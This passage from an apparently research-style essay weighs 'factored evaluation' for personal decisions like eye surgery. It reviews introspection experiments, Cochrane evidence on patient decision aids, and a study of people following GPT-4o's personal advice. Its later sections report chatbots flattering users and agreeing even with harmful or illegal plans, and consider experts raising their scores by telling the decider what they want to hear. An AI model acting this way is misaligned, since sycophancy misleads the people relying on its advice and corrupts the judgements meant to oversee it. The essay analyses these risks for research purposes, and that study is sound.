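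These experiments only weakly support a general rule against giving reasons. They were small, and a direct replication of the jam study is hard to find. Tordesillas and Chaiken (1999) returned to the choice of courses in *Thinking too much or too little?*, but they changed the procedure to examine why introspection had the effect. According to the article in The MIT Press Reader, most of the jam tasters gave their reasons only after trying all five jams, so they may have mixed up or forgotten some of the tastes. In an early version, five people gave reasons straight after tasting each jam, and their ratings were closer to the experts', though five people are too few to conclude much from.

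A related claim, that unconscious thought handles complex decisions better, has done badly in later tests. Some researchers based it on an early experiment in which people chose between four fictional cars. Of those distracted by puzzles, 60% picked the best car, compared with 25% of those who had thought about the choice. A later experiment with almost 400 people found no such advantage under any condition tested. This does not refute the poster study, which was about giving reasons rather than distraction, but it is a reason to be cautious about striking results from small samples.

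Choosing a poster or a jam also differs from deciding on surgery because the students already had the information they needed. Analysing their reasons could only change how they weighed that information. Most people considering surgery don't know the risks, so they have much more to gain from dividing up the question. A judge could reduce the danger of distorting a person's judgement by asking for their overall preference before going through the factors. If the factors favour a different choice, the judge could ask again.

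### Patient decision aids

Patient decision aids, which are widely used in medicine, already divide personal decisions into parts. These leaflets, videos and websites describe the options and the likely benefits and harms of each, and often help patients work out what matters to them. In terms of factored evaluation, the aid contains answers to the factual subquestions and may include questions about preferences, but the patient combines these into a decision, usually together with a doctor.

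Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical research, has combined the trials in which some adults used such an aid and others had usual care. Its 2024 review, *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions*, covered 209 studies with 107,698 participants and 71 different decisions, from cancer screening to joint replacement. *The Meaning of Screening*, a paper about an educational game for prenatal testing, summarises the main results:

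- Knowledge rose by 12 points on a scale of 100.
- People were almost twice as likely to have an accurate idea of the risks (a ratio of 1.94, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.64 to 2.34).
- People were more likely to make choices that fitted their values when the aid included a part that helped them clarify those values.
- People felt less conflict about the decision, and there was no evidence of more anxiety or regret.

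This is much stronger evidence than the jam and poster experiments, at least for decisions in which people lack information. The gain in knowledge is the easiest result to trust, because a test of knowledge has right answers. The trials had weaknesses. According to the review's abstract, it was unclear in 161 studies whether participants and staff knew who had received the aid, and in 100 whether all the results had been reported.

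A choice that matches the values someone stated that day may still disappoint them a month later if the aid changed what they say they value, as giving reasons did with the posters. The lack of evidence for more regret is encouraging, though.

Individual trials also show that one measure of success can improve while another doesn't. *Impact of a Digital Decision Aid* reports on people in Hong Kong choosing between in-person therapy and guided internet therapy. The aid reduced their conflict about the decision but did not significantly change their satisfaction with it. In *Use of a decision aid did not decrease decisional conflict*, Gong, Park and colleagues (2017) studied 80 patients with carpal tunnel syndrome, a painful wrist condition. They gave half of the patients a six-minute video about surgery and its alternatives, but it did not reduce their conflict about whether to have the operation.

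Developers have also built decision aids for eye surgery. For *Development of a web-based patient decision aid for myopia laser correction method* (2024), Delshad Aghdam, Zarei and Mohammadi interviewed patients and eye specialists before designing a guide to the different laser methods. Interviews seem a better way to find the relevant factors than a handful of Reddit posts. *Evaluation of a Patient Decision Aid for Refractive Eye Surgery* describes another aid, EyeChoose, which also does the recombination by recommending a type of surgery to college-aged students based on their medical history and preferences. But its users have already decided on surgery, so it doesn't answer Ought's question.

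All these aids rely on developers who are trying to inform the patient. Factored evaluation is meant for experts who may have other aims and could exploit a question about values. For example, an expert paid to promote surgery would want the judge to ask how much the person enjoys swimming, because that question draws attention to a benefit of surgery.

### Advice that people follow

People now take many personal decisions to language models, which usually give advice with no competing adviser. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, examined what happens after people get such advice. Most of the 2,302 participants, a sample representative of the UK, spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. The researchers contacted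 everyone again two to three weeks later.

Of those who had discussed a personal matter, 75.6% said they had followed the model's advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. People didn't seem more cautious when more was at stake. More than 60% followed advice that a model had rated as high-stakes, meaning consequential, hard to reverse or time-consuming to carry out.

The advice did not measurably improve their lives. Those who discussed a personal matter felt slightly worse than the hobby group straight after the conversation, and no different at the follow-up. People who followed the advice reported greater well-being than those who ignored it, but this was equally true of advice about hobbies. Those who followed advice may have been more motivated to change something, or more inclined to give positive answers.

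Luettgau and colleagues also tested whether it helps if the model knows more about the person. For half of those who received personal advice, the model could see their demographic details and their answers to questionnaires about their situation. These people followed its advice slightly more often than the other half (77.7% against 73.6%) and reported slightly higher well-being at the follow-up, though still no higher than the hobby group. This is modest evidence for interactive questioning. The questionnaires were fixed, however, whereas a judge could ask better questions as the conversation went on.

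The results don't show that the advice was bad. Professionals helped build an automatic filter for harmful advice. Only 0.09% of the model's messages were potentially harmful, and the filter replaced those before anyone saw them. One short conversation may be too little to change someone's general well-being, and the participants reported their own behaviour. But the study does show that people's willingness to act on advice is a poor measure of how much it helps them.

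In factored evaluation, if the judge is also the person making the decision, experts can raise their scores by telling that person what they want to hear. In an exploratory analysis, Luettgau and colleagues found that people followed advice more often when the model had flattered them, although a broader measure of sycophancy had no clear relationship with following advice. HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026) describes a study in *Science* which found that chatbots tended to agree with people who asked for personal advice, even when those people described harmful or illegal behaviour. Fortune (2026) noted that the study did not propose specific solutions, though Anthropic and OpenAI pointed to their recent work on reducing sycophancy.

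Dividing the judging should help with part of this problem. A stranger who checks what a clinical trial reported has no stake in the decision and no reason to feel flattered by the answer. A rival expert can also contradict comforting advice. But questions about preferences have to go back to the person making the decision, who may still favor a flattering answer, such as that they have always been brave enough for surgery.

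### What would count as a good decision

Judging whether factored evaluation works for personal decisions requires a standard for a good decision. According to *Establishing the effectiveness of patient decision aids*, researchers who study these aids judge a decision by whether it was informed and based on the patient's values. They can apply this standard without waiting to see how the decision turns out, but its weakness is that it takes the patient's stated values as given.

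Later regret partly measures luck, although it seems a more natural measure. Someone can make a sensible choice, suffer a rare complication and regret it for life. Someone who keeps their glasses may never regret it because they never find out what they missed, so the measure might favour caution. One person's regret is therefore weak evidence of how well they decided. Researchers would have to assign many people at random to different ways of deciding and compare how many in each group have regrets. They would need about 435 people in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share with regrets from 10% to 5%, and they would have to follow them for years if regrets are slow to appear.

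Measuring general well-being avoids asking people to assess their own choices, but well-being depends on so much else that even a good decision about glasses may have no detectable effect on it. Participants in the AI Security Institute's study had chosen problems that mattered to them, but the researchers could still learn little about the advice from their well-being. People may also reasonably choose things that don't make them happier, such as a demanding job they consider worthwhile.

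Perhaps the most appealing standard is the choice the person would make with full information. It allows for unusual preferences and doesn't judge a decision wrong because of an unlucky outcome. It resembles the standard Irving and Askell proposed for moral questions, and nobody can observe it directly for the same reason. Information also may not convey what an outcome is like to live with. A patient can read that some people see halos around lights after surgery without knowing how much this would bother them.

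Researchers could get close to this standard by starting with smaller decisions. For example, someone could use factored evaluation to choose between two films they have not seen, answering questions about their tastes while rival experts argue for each film. They would then watch both and say which they preferred. That answer would serve as the ground truth, as the hidden article did in the text experiments, and the researchers could compare factored evaluation with a single recommendation or a quick look at the trailers. They could ask again a few weeks later, in case the reasons given during the questioning had temporarily changed the person's mind. Holiday rentals or short courses would allow similar tests with somewhat more at stake, but eye surgery would not, because nobody can try both the surgery and a lifetime of glasses.
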